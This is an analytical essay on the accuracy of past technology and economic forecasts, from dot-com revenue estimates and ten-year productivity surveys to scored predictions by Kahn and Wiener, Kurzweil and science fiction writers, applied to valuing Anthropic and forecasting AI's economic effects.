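Stock analysts made narrower forecasts than Forrester's, usually of a single company's revenue over the next quarter or year. Wong, Trueman and Zhang (2001) found that from 1998 to 2000 analysts almost always underestimated internet firms' revenues. *Top Line and Bottom Line Forecasts* (Bagnoli, Kallapur and Watts, 2001) found that analysts were too pessimistic about revenue and earnings. After the crash, their revenue forecasts became less biased and more accurate, mostly for companies that were losing money.

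Some of the pessimism may have been deliberate. Bagnoli and colleagues found that the share prices of loss-making firms responded to surprises in revenue but not in earnings, so these firms had good reason to want revenue forecasts they could beat. But low forecasts weren't unique to the bubble. In *The Value of Software*, Dursteler, Gómez-Cram and Lawrence (2022) studied three decades of software companies and found that both analysts and managers failed to predict over a third of the companies' growth.

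Revenue forecasts were too low while share prices were too high, and a made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose an online shop has revenue of $100 million, and investors value it at $10 billion. Each year analysts expect revenue to grow by 40%, but it grows by 50%. After ten years, revenue is $5.8 billion. If the shop keeps 5% of that as profit, it earns $288 million, and at 20 times profit, a fairly normal price for a mature company, it is worth $5.8 billion. The investors have lost 42% of their money, even though revenue beat the forecast every year. To earn 10% a year, they needed revenue to grow by 74% a year.

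Ofek and Richardson, in *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices*, did this calculation for 400 real companies at their prices in February 2000. Most had no profits, so the authors generously assumed that each group already earned the profit margin of its older counterpart. They then used the formula:

price/profit today = [(1 + g) / (1 + r)]^T × price/profit later

Here g is the yearly growth of profit, r is the return that investors require, and T is the number of years of unusual growth. The formula assumes that the companies reinvest all their profits.

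The 50 e-commerce companies were worth $72.7 billion, on revenue of $4.46 billion and losses of $3.57 billion. At the 1.9% margin of ordinary retailers they would have earned $85 million, so they were valued at 856 times that profit. For investors to earn 10% a year for ten years, with the shares then priced at 20 times profit, the companies needed about $9.4 billion of profit in 2010, or $496 billion of revenue at the same margin. The Census Bureau's total for all US online retail that year was $167 billion. Even at the 4.2% margin that Amazon reached in 2005, they would have needed $224 billion of revenue. The Census total leaves out travel and sales abroad, which some of these companies had, but those sales seem unlikely to close the gap.

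Growth in sales also may not become profit. McKinsey Quarterly's *Valuing dot-coms after the fall* argued that an industry's structure determines how much its companies earn. Online shops sell things customers can easily buy elsewhere, so competition pushes prices down and customers keep most of the benefit. The author's wife loved the eToys website but often found a toy there and bought it from another seller.

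A share price can reflect optimists' forecasts more than pessimists'. Pessimists can bet against a company by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. Ofek and Richardson argue that this was difficult and risky with internet shares, so optimists set the prices. In spring 2000, insiders became free to sell shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and prices began to reflect the views of more skeptical people.

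Even investors who picked the right company could pay too much. Amazon's shares fell from $107 to $7 in the crash and later passed $700, according to Wikipedia's *Dot-com bubble*.

### Apple, OS/2 and the tablet PC

Scientific American's *Use It Better* collects some clearer forecasts of which companies would win. The magazine chose them because they were wrong, so they are not a representative sample.

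In February 1996 *Fortune* wrote that by the time readers saw its story, Apple would no longer be an independent company. In June 1997 Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Apple "already dead". Apple is now worth $5.1 trillion, more than any other listed company, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Apple was in real trouble at the time of these forecasts, and the forecasters couldn't have known how much would change after Steve Jobs returned to run it in September 1997. A Forrester analyst was more careful in January 1996, saying that Apple "as we know it" was finished. That forecast is much harder to call wrong, since the Apple that succeeded was a very different company.

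Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft, wrote in 1987 that OS/2 was destined to be the most important operating system of all time, but Microsoft's own Windows beat it. In 2002 he predicted that within five years tablet PCs, which people wrote on with a stylus, would be the most popular kind of PC sold in America. Tablets did become popular, but only after 2010, and the leading one was Apple's iPad.

### What Anthropic's share price assumes

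Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record. According to ABC News, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gave a much lower valuation at nearly the same closing price, probably because the two reports counted different shares.

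The dot-com arithmetic can be roughly applied to Anthropic at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. If investors who buy at that price want 10% a year for ten years, and the shares then sell for 20 times profit, the company must earn about $227 billion a year by 2036. If a quarter of its revenue is profit, it needs about $910 billion in annual revenue.

This isn't a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and nobody can work one out from the price. The price combines several guesses:

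value today = market × share × profit margin × price/profit later / (1 + r)^T

Anthropic would be worth the same with 30% of a $3 trillion market as with 10% of a $9 trillion market. The price could also reflect a small chance of enormous success. If investors saw a 20% chance that the company was worth $8.75 trillion and an 80% chance that it was worth nothing, the average would be $1.75 trillion, even though they thought it would probably fail. The shares also fell 13% between the opening and the close, when expectations for 2036 can hardly have changed that much. Only about 5% of the company was on offer, so if most other holders couldn't yet sell, optimists may have had the same influence on the price as in 1999.

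Estimates of Anthropic's value differ widely. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reported that the research firm New Constructs thinks a $2 trillion valuation would require twice Nvidia's profits by 2035, and that Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that anyone can say what the AI industry will look like in five years, so the results of valuation models depend mostly on their assumptions. This seems right for low valuations as well as high ones.

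Anthropic is a much more substantial business than most dot-coms were. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, notes that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier. But it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in those six months, excluding a large one-off charge, and its growth slowed in the third quarter as OpenAI gained market share. A forecaster choosing the leading AI company by growth might have chosen a different one in September than in June.

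### Why the right date wouldn't identify the winner

If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, the company that builds it might make a fortune, or a rival might match it within months and force prices down. The money could also go to chip makers, data centre owners, or businesses that use AI and pay very little for it. Damodaran (2026), in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*, expects these groups to fare differently even if AI creates large and profitable markets.

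Forecasts of total AI revenue also don't show which companies will earn it. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, report several estimates that companies need an extra $2.4 to $3.0 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify their spending. Even if the industry earns that much, Anthropic may not earn its share. Baker (2026), in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, thinks that cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, can do most of what customers want, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will reach the revenue it needs. He goes too far in saying that almost nobody has a use for the most advanced models, given how fast Anthropic's sales have grown. But his main argument could hold even if AI succeeds, since online shopping succeeded and most of the benefit went to shoppers.

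The best reason to expect AI to be different is that a company with automated researchers could use them to build better ones, and so extend its lead. A toy shop such as eToys had no comparable way to extend its lead. If an AI company did this, being first could matter far more than it did for eToys, and the date when automated researchers arrive would be more closely connected to which company wins. An investor would still have to know which company would be first, and whether its rivals or a government would end its lead.

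For the same reason, the failure of an AI company would be weak evidence against short timelines. eToys went bankrupt in 2001, but US online retail sales grew by 23% that year. A crash across the whole industry would matter more, because it could reduce funding for computing power and so delay the technology.

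## Forecasts of economic and social effects

The dot-com crash ruined eToys, but it didn't stop the growth in productivity (output per hour of work) that many people expected from the internet. US productivity grew by 3.0% a year from 1997 to 2000 and by 3.4% a year from 2001 to 2004, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth*. As the Brookings economist Alice Rivlin argued in *The “New Economy”* in 2001, the fall of the Nasdaq was not evidence for or against economists' hopes for the technology.

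A technology's impact can be small even when adoption is high. Broadband reached half of American homes in 2007. Yet productivity grew by only 1.4% a year from then until 2019 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*). Much of what people do online saves no labour, and some of the benefits never enter the statistics. If a website saves somebody a trip to the bank, the free time doesn't count as output. *The Economy and the Internet* (Rivlin and Litan, 2001) points out that if online competition forces a shop to cut its profit margin, customers gain what the owner loses and productivity stays the same.

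### Ten-year productivity forecasts

The best record of impact forecasts comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of economists at banks, consultancies and universities. Every first quarter, they forecast average productivity growth over the current year and the next nine, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files*. A forecast from early 1995 covers 1995 to 2004.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the answers up to 2004, and the Philadelphia Fed's *A Rebound Is Expected in the First Quarter* (2006) gives the next two. The outcomes in the table are averages of the official annual growth rates.

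| Survey | Forecast (% a year) | Actual (% a year) | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.6 | 2.90 | 0.55 |
| 1996 | 1.5 | 3.01 | 0.50 |
| 1997 | 1.4 | 2.91 | 0.48 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 2.89 | 0.52 |
| 1999 | 1.7 | 2.69 | 0.63 |
| 2000 | 2.4 | 2.67 | 0.90 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 2.68 | 0.93 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.41 | 0.91 |
| 2003 | 2.4 | 2.07 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 2.6 | 1.74 | 1.49 |
| 2005 | 2.50 | 1.54 | 1.62 |
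| 2006 | 2.44 | 1.45 | 1.68 |

Before the surge, economists expected about half the growth that followed. By 2004 they expected fast growth to last, but it was already ending. The twelve ten-year periods overlap too much to be independent tests. They cover one speed-up and one slowdown, and the forecasters missed both.

The exact ratios depend on the measure of productivity, which the survey doesn't define, and on later revisions. An older official series, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *10-year annual growth rate of real gross domestic product*, shows 2.5% rather than 2.7% for the ten years to 2009, a difference too small to change the pattern.

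The errors also look larger when measured by growth rates than by output. The 1996 forecast implied that output per hour of work would rise 16% over ten years, and it rose about 35%. Forecasters expected about half the actual growth, but their forecast of output per hour at the end of the decade was only 14% too low.

Official forecasters made much the same mistakes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of 1.2% a year for the ten years to 2006 and 1.4% for the ten years to 2008, but actual growth in its own series was 2.8% and 2.5%. It raised its projection to 2.8% for the ten years to 2010, slightly above the actual 2.5%.

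More detailed analysis didn't help much either. *The Sources of the Second Surge of U.S. Productivity* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2006) broke past productivity growth down by its causes and projected that private-sector productivity would grow 2.6% a year over the next decade. The nearest official measure grew about 1.5% a year.

The ten-year productivity forecasts from 2000 and 2001 were the most accurate in the table, coming within 10% of the outcome, but they looked foolish at first. An economist at the Chicago Fed found that forecasters raised their long-run expectations around the turn of the millennium, just as the economy began to weaken (Krane 2003). In early 2001 they expected GDP to grow by between 2.3% and 3.2% that year, and it grew by about 0.5%. At that point, it was reasonable to conclude that the boom had made them too optimistic.

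### Why the forecasts lagged

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes how economists changed their long-run forecasts:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old forecast)

Each year, forecasters in effect moved about a ninth of the way towards the latest figure. If growth suddenly rises from 1.5% to 2.9% and stays there, somebody who follows this rule needs between five and six years to get halfway. The caution is sensible, because single years are so erratic. Productivity grew by 3.4% in 2010 and not at all in 2011. But it means that forecasters recognise a lasting change only when much of it has already happened. (The jump in 2000 was faster than that, partly because statisticians had just revised past growth upwards.)

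Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, the best-known sceptic about the internet's economic importance, also raised his estimates of trend growth as the data changed. Edge and colleagues report that he put the trend at 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. Dividing these estimates by actual growth over the following ten years gives ratios of about 0.7, 0.8 and 1.2. As forecasts, the first two were therefore too low and the 2003 figure was too high, although Gordon was estimating the current trend rather than predicting the next ten years.

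Forecasters would have done better in these years by ignoring recent growth and predicting the average for 1948 to 1995. According to the Federal Reserve's *Change in Output per Hour, 1948-2007*, productivity grew by 2.7% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.5% from 1974 to 1995, or about 2.1% a year on average. Predicting 2.1% in all twelve surveys would have produced an average error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the professionals.

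That rule would have failed badly in the 1970s. The President's Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8% in 1970 and gradually lowered it to 1.5% by 1979. Productivity then grew by 1.4% a year in the 1980s, so the Council was right to lower its estimate, and a forecaster who kept to 2.8% would have predicted twice the actual growth. The slow period lasted more than twenty years, while the fast one lasted only about ten. A long-run average works well when a change is temporary, but in 1999 nobody could tell how long the new growth would last.

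### How much of the growth came from the internet

Robert Litan and Rivlin led a Brookings project that tried to forecast the internet's own contribution to productivity growth. They asked experts on eight sectors, including carmaking, health care and trucking, to look at the firms that used the internet best and estimate what would happen if the others caught up. Andrew McAfee of Harvard, for example, started with the equipment maker Cisco, which said it saved more than 5% of its costs. He assumed that most manufacturers would stay well behind Cisco and estimated savings of 1% to 2% over five years, or 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of productivity growth a year. In health care, processing an insurance claim cost $10 to $15 on paper and might cost a few cents on the web.

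Rivlin reported that the project added up its sector estimates and guessed that the internet could add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth over about five years. Productivity growth averaged 2.8% from 1996 to 2000 and 3.2% from 2001 to 2005. The increase of about 0.3 points is within the forecast range, so the forecast looks successful.

But the forecast's accuracy depends on what growth would have been without the internet, which nobody knows. When Rivlin and Litan wrote, official forecasters expected growth to slow to about 2%. Actual growth was 1.2 points higher, more than twice the top of Rivlin and Litan's range, but the internet is unlikely to have caused all of the difference. Jorgenson and colleagues found that factors other than information technology mattered more after 2000 than before. Rivlin and Litan also warned that most of the savings would be impossible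 to attribute to the internet alone. The size of their forecast is plausible, but it can't be confirmed.

They also noted that many of the gains would happen only once. A hospital that moves its claims online saves money that year, but it can't repeat the gain. Productivity growth should therefore fall back once most firms have made the change. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it fell from 2.7% a year between 2001 and 2007 to 1.1% a year between 2007 and late 2016, though the financial crisis must have contributed too.

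Gordon thought that the benefits of information technology had stayed mostly within the technology industry, and ranked the internet only thirteenth among the major innovations of the past century. That ranking looks more reasonable after the slowdown than it did in 2001. Paul Krugman went much further in 1998, predicting that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's economic impact had been "no greater than the fax machine's" (quoted in Smith 2026, *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*). The forecast has no unit, since nobody kept figures on the fax machine's impact, but it is hard to think of a measure that would make it right.

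### The Long Boom

The most famous optimistic forecast was "The Long Boom", by Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden, which *Wired* magazine published in July 1997. It described 25 years of prosperity, driven by new technology and open markets, in which the world economy could eventually double every dozen years, or grow by about 6% a year. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% or 4% a year since then.

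In the United States, the productivity boom lasted about ten years rather than 25. From 2005 to 2019, productivity growth averaged 1.4%, no better than before the boom. Still, *Wired*'s 1997 forecast was a better guide to the next eight years than that of the professional forecasters, who expected 1.4% just before the fastest growth in decades.

It is also hard to say what would have proved Schwartz and Leyden wrong. They called their article a scenario and listed ten things that could spoil it, including a plague and the failure of new technologies to raise productivity. Bill Gates made safer predictions in 1999, describing what people would do without saying how much the economy would grow. Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* credits him with foreseeing that people would carry small devices to read the news, check flights and do business. He set no date, so this forecast could fail only if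 people never did these things.

### Schools, elections and trust

In 2004 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked internet experts where the internet had fallen short of their expectations over the previous ten years. The answers, reported in *The Future of the Internet I*, often mention education, health care and civic life. Charles Firestone of the Aspen Institute had expected more distance learning, earlier online voting and more damage to local shops. Other things came sooner than the experts expected, including good search engines, online shopping, file sharing, spam and identity theft. One respondent had been thinking of email and said that the Web "took us completely by surprise".

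The disappointments came mostly where an institution had to change its rules, budgets and jobs. One teacher couldn't move a school's lessons online, whereas anyone could start a blog or send junk email in bulk. Rivlin had expected something similar in 2001, when she called educational institutions "extraordinarily resistant to change". The experts' answers are limited evidence, though, because they were recalling their old expectations from memory and Pew chose which answers to print.

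The same survey asked about predictions for 2014, which are hard to score. According to Elon University, the researchers deliberately put several claims in each one to start a discussion. One prediction was that the internet would make people's social networks far larger and that this would enhance trust in society. By 2014 Facebook had more than a billion users, but few people would say that society had become more trusting. Another was that at least one "devastating" attack would hit the country's information networks or power grid within ten years. No attack had caused a national blackout by then, though a generous grader might count one of the large data thefts. A third was that surveillance through networked devices would lead to more arrests. It didn't specify how many more, so even a tiny increase would make it true.

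Elon University compared the predictions about trust and civic life with its collection of statements from 1990 to 1995 and found that most of the earlier commentators had leaned the same way. Forecasters had evidently been roughly right about the spread of the technology and had assumed that good social effects would follow.

### Why benefits can come late

Paul David, an economic historian, argued in 1990 that computers might take decades to raise productivity because electric motors had. His account of American factories runs roughly as follows:

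- A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners had to place machines where the shafts could reach them, whatever the order of the work.
- The first owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the same shafts. They saved some energy, but the work went on as before.
- The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest.
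- This required new buildings and people who knew how to design them. Few owners would scrap a working factory for that, so most waited until the old one wore out and electricity became cheaper.

In 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Rinehart (2026), who retold this history to a US Senate committee, dates the change in production methods to after 1914–17 and also credits looser regulation. From 1917 to 1927, US productivity grew by 3.8% a year, a record for any ten-year period.

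David's comparison held up well at first, since productivity accelerated about five years after he published it. But electricity wasn't the only cause of the record growth in the 1920s, when carmakers and others also adopted the assembly line and trucks and cars spread across the country. The comparison also relies on a technology that eventually succeeded. Many others started slowly and never had much effect, so a slow start alone doesn't show whether a new technology will succeed.

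The internet fits the pattern badly. Productivity growth rose sharply in 1996, before most firms had done much with the web, and slowed around 2005, when firms that had reorganized around it should have been seeing gains. David's argument could still hold if the surge was a delayed gain from computers bought in the 1970s and 1980s, but then the gains from the internet should have come in the 2010s, when productivity grew only about 1.2% a year.

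### The productivity J-curve

In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson instead attributed part of the delay to the way statisticians measure output. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work. The hours spent on this count as labour, but the improved way of working doesn't count as output, because nobody sells it. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, has applied this idea to AI.

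Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work, so output and measured productivity fall by 10%. If the new methods are worth as much as the ten missing units, the firm has lost nothing. Later the ten return to their old jobs, and the new methods let everybody make 15% more. Output rises from 90 to 115, which looks like growth of 28%, although the true improvement is 15%. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs well above its starting point, somewhat like the letter J.

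This could explain why productivity grew so fast after 2000, when firms had cut back their spending on technology and were using what they had already built. But the theory is hard to refute. Weak growth can mean that firms are investing in ways nobody counts, or that the technology isn't much use, and it's hard to know which without a separate measure of the hidden investment. The theory also doesn't predict when growth will pick up.

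Redesign work that isn't counted as output lowers measured productivity growth only while the amount of that work is increasing. A firm that keeps ten people on redesign every year has a lower level of measured productivity, but its growth rate returns to normal after the first year. If a fifth of the economy moved 5% of its working hours into redesigning around AI, measured productivity would fall once, by about 1%, which could hide a modest benefit from AI but not a transformative one.

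### AI's economic effects so far

AI has so far raised US output mainly because companies are spending so much on it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't add to US output, so the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made households richer and led them to spend more, which brings the total to about 0.6%.

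These figures leave out any effect of AI on productivity. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if it is never used, as laying unused fibre did in 2000. Furman sees signs of a productivity gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

In July, Furman estimated that productivity had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 and that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total over that period, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. First Trust's *Is Productivity Growth Picking Up* puts growth in the previous twelve years at 1.5% a year. The faster pace has therefore added about four percentage points to productivity growth since 2019, and on Furman's estimate AI accounts for roughly an eighth of that.

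Other economists disagree about whether even that much is visible. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent pickup probably comes from causes older than generative AI. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that productivity was falling in 2026 once he allowed for equipment as well as labour. By contrast, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the claim that the economy is already moving into the J-curve's "harvest phase". Mihov's falling figures could be read as the J-curve's dip and the strong growth of 2025 as its upturn, but both readings can't be right about the same economy within a year or so unless different firms are at different stages. Furman thinks they are. He roughly estimates that about 10% of firms have made large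 gains, some have lost output while they experiment, and most have barely started.

Forecasts of AI's effect differ far more than estimates of its effect so far. The median economist in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) expects productivity to grow by 1.8% a year until 2035. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, likewise predicts useful but probably not revolutionary effects. Furman's best guess is about 2.5% a year, which he contrasts with the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After ten years, an hour of work would produce about 20% more at 1.8%, 28% more at 2.5%, and 2.6 times as much at 10%.

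Some economists try to infer AI's future economic effect from what companies spend. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. In their model, spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7. This estimate reflects the expectations of companies that know more about AI than most economists do. But telecom carriers also invested heavily for traffic that didn't come, so large investments are weak evidence that the expected growth will follow.

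The economists' 1.8% is weak evidence too, because it seems to contain very little information about AI. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020), the forecast was 1.4%. Applying the rule that Edge and colleagues found to that figure, with growth of 2.1% in each of the next six years, gives 1.76% for 2026. Somebody who had never heard of AI could therefore have reached nearly the same number as the economists, though they may well have thought hard about it. In early 1999, after three years of faster growth, the forecast in the same survey was still 1.7%, a full percentage point too low. At the other extreme, growth of 10% a year would be more than two and a half times the US record, set in the decade of the assembly line and the electric factory.

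## Error rates across many technologies and the search for a general rule

Forecasts of online shopping and productivity were sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. Such errors may be peculiar to the internet or normal for new technologies. Researchers have scored larger collections of old forecasts for accuracy, on subjects from space travel to farming. A rule that held across all of them would be better evidence about AI timelines than the record of one technology.

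### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked how many had arrived in time. Eight experts graded each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or better. About 45% passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016). Forecasts such as "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts to homes got the best grades, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining got the worst.

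Accuracy varied widely by field. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), another version of the same paper, sorts the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the computing and communication forecasts were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. The paper suggests that Moore's law may have made computing easier to predict. Or the particular computing forecasts on the list may have been easier to get right, since many businesses already used computers in 1967. Nobody asked other experts at the time how likely each item was.

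The grading also barely measures timing. An innovation passed whether it arrived in 1975 or 1999, so the test could reveal only where Kahn and Wiener expected too much. They could have been far too cautious about computers and still have scored 80%.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have been much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. That statement is ambiguous, so Muehlhauser infers their meaning from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than these. If they gave each of the 100 a probability of 92% and 45% came true, their Brier score was about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every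 time.

Karnofsky is more favourable in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He thinks people often get 40–50% of their interesting long-range predictions right but state them with far too much confidence. On this view, the predictions are still useful if readers ignore the stated confidence. That seems fair for deciding which possibilities to take seriously, but a reader who needs a date or a probability has to correct for the overconfidence.

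### Which forecasts do better

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared technology forecasts on nine attributes, including where they came from and who published them. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, but the data didn't show why.

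The study grew out of work for the US Defense Department on about 300 forecasts. Carie Mullins, who co-wrote it, extended that work in a 2012 report. According to New Space Economy, her team found 2,279 forecasts in 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a random guess.

A third study, commissioned by Muehlhauser, examined forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 of them from 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's book, and checked the outcomes of 435. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the lead time before or after the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Economic forecasts had the lowest success rate,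 at 18%, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population.

The success rates by method were:

- 48% for quantitative trend analysis
- 41% for qualitative trend analysis
- 38% for models
- 30% for scenarios
- 16% for expert opinion

This is weaker evidence against asking experts than it looks, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND study of 1964, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from a single NASA report. The RAND forecasts may have done badly because of their subjects or their date. Some were also worded in ways that made them hard to grade. For example, one predicted a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942.

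Mullins's statistics don't support her conclusion that every method did better than a random guess. Her test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and the lack of such a result isn't evidence that the method was better. Without a few extreme cases, the experts' success rate was 17%, below the 21% expected from guessing.

The 21% success rate for guessing is also fairly arbitrary. It is based on the assumption that an event could happen at any time within 59 years, and the average forecast had a window of about 12 years. If the range were 40 years instead, guessing would succeed about 29% of the time, nearly as often as the scenarios did. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doesn't find this benchmark convincing either.

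The success rate hardly changed with lead time. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for forecasts of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But the allowed error grew with lead time, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still pass, while a 30-year forecast could miss by nine. The steady success rate therefore suggests that errors in years grew roughly in proportion to lead time, which gives some support for measuring delays as ratios.

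Mullins, like Fye and colleagues, reports that forecasts were as likely to come true early as late, which would mean there is no general reason to push forecast dates back. But these studies don't rule out a general tendency to expect things too soon. Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that had happened, which covered 236 of the 423 forecasts in her analysis. If half of those 236 came late and the other 187 forecasts all named too early a date, then 72% of the 423 named too early a date. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 187 predicted that something would stay as it was, and such a forecast can't be early or late. Mullins also left out twelve forecasts that missed by more than 23 years, apparently all because the event came late.

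Some collections have much higher scores. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) judged 1990s forecasts about weapons and other military systems in 2020 to be quite accurate. According to an article in War on the Rocks, such forecasts are about 70–80% correct. Armies often take decades to develop and replace equipment, so a well-informed author in the 1990s could probably foresee much of what they would be using in 2020. The higher success rate, 75% compared with 35% in Mullins's collection, needn't mean that the military forecasters were more skilled.

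### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted the future of computing since the 1980s, and estimates of his accuracy range from about 7% to 86%. The higher figure is his own, and his business partner Peter Diamandis helped to spread it. Kurzweil counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they came true but missed the predicted date by a year or two. Under a strict grading, 4 of the 59 predictions on a Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited were correct.

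The near misses explain little of this gap, since the higher figure would still be 78% without them. The two counts cover different sets of predictions, which must explain some of it. Most of the rest probably comes from how literally the grader reads each prediction. Kurzweil expected telephones in the early 2000s to translate between people speaking different languages. Software for this existed by 2010, but hardly anyone could have used it to hold a conversation. A generous grader can give credit because the software existed, while a strict grader will say that it didn't do what Kurzweil described.

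Graders also have to decide what counts as a prediction. Adding three borderline cases to the strict count would raise it to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

Two other projects graded predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book, and Karnofsky summarises the results. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. The predictions for 2019 did much worse. 52% were false, and the false and weakly false ones together outnumbered the others by almost three to one. About 12% of the individual grades for 2019 were "true", but if we average the grades for each prediction, only 3 of 105 predictions round to "true". Graders often disagreed about which predictions deserved the top grade.

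These projects put Kurzweil somewhere between the two extremes, and he was more often too optimistic about 2019 than about 2009.

### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict technology when they weren't chosen for having been right. So he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, searched it for predictions, and paid people to help grade the hundreds it found. The table uses predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses, and the last two columns show the results if these are counted as wrong or as right.

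| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without these | If they count as wrong | If they count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov's score changes by 21 percentage points depending on one decision about ambiguous cases, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the three forecasters. Some of the hits are also doubtful. For example, one passage that Arb's graders marked as right is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

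But some of the predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground.

Arb graded the difficulty of each prediction, from things already generally known to things with no trend to extrapolate. Heinlein got only 1 of 17 difficult predictions right. Clarke, oddly, did better on difficult predictions (58%) than overall (47%), and so did Asimov, by a smaller margin. These samples are small, and difficulty is hard to judge once we know what happened.

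Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He argues that these writers put very little effort into their predictions, so people who spend thousands of hours on forecasts of transformative AI should do better. But there is little evidence that effort helps this much. Kahn and Wiener's book drew on five years of work at a research institute, and its score of 45% is almost the same as Asimov's and Clarke's. Karnofsky had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so the result suited his argument, although he published all the predictions for others to check.

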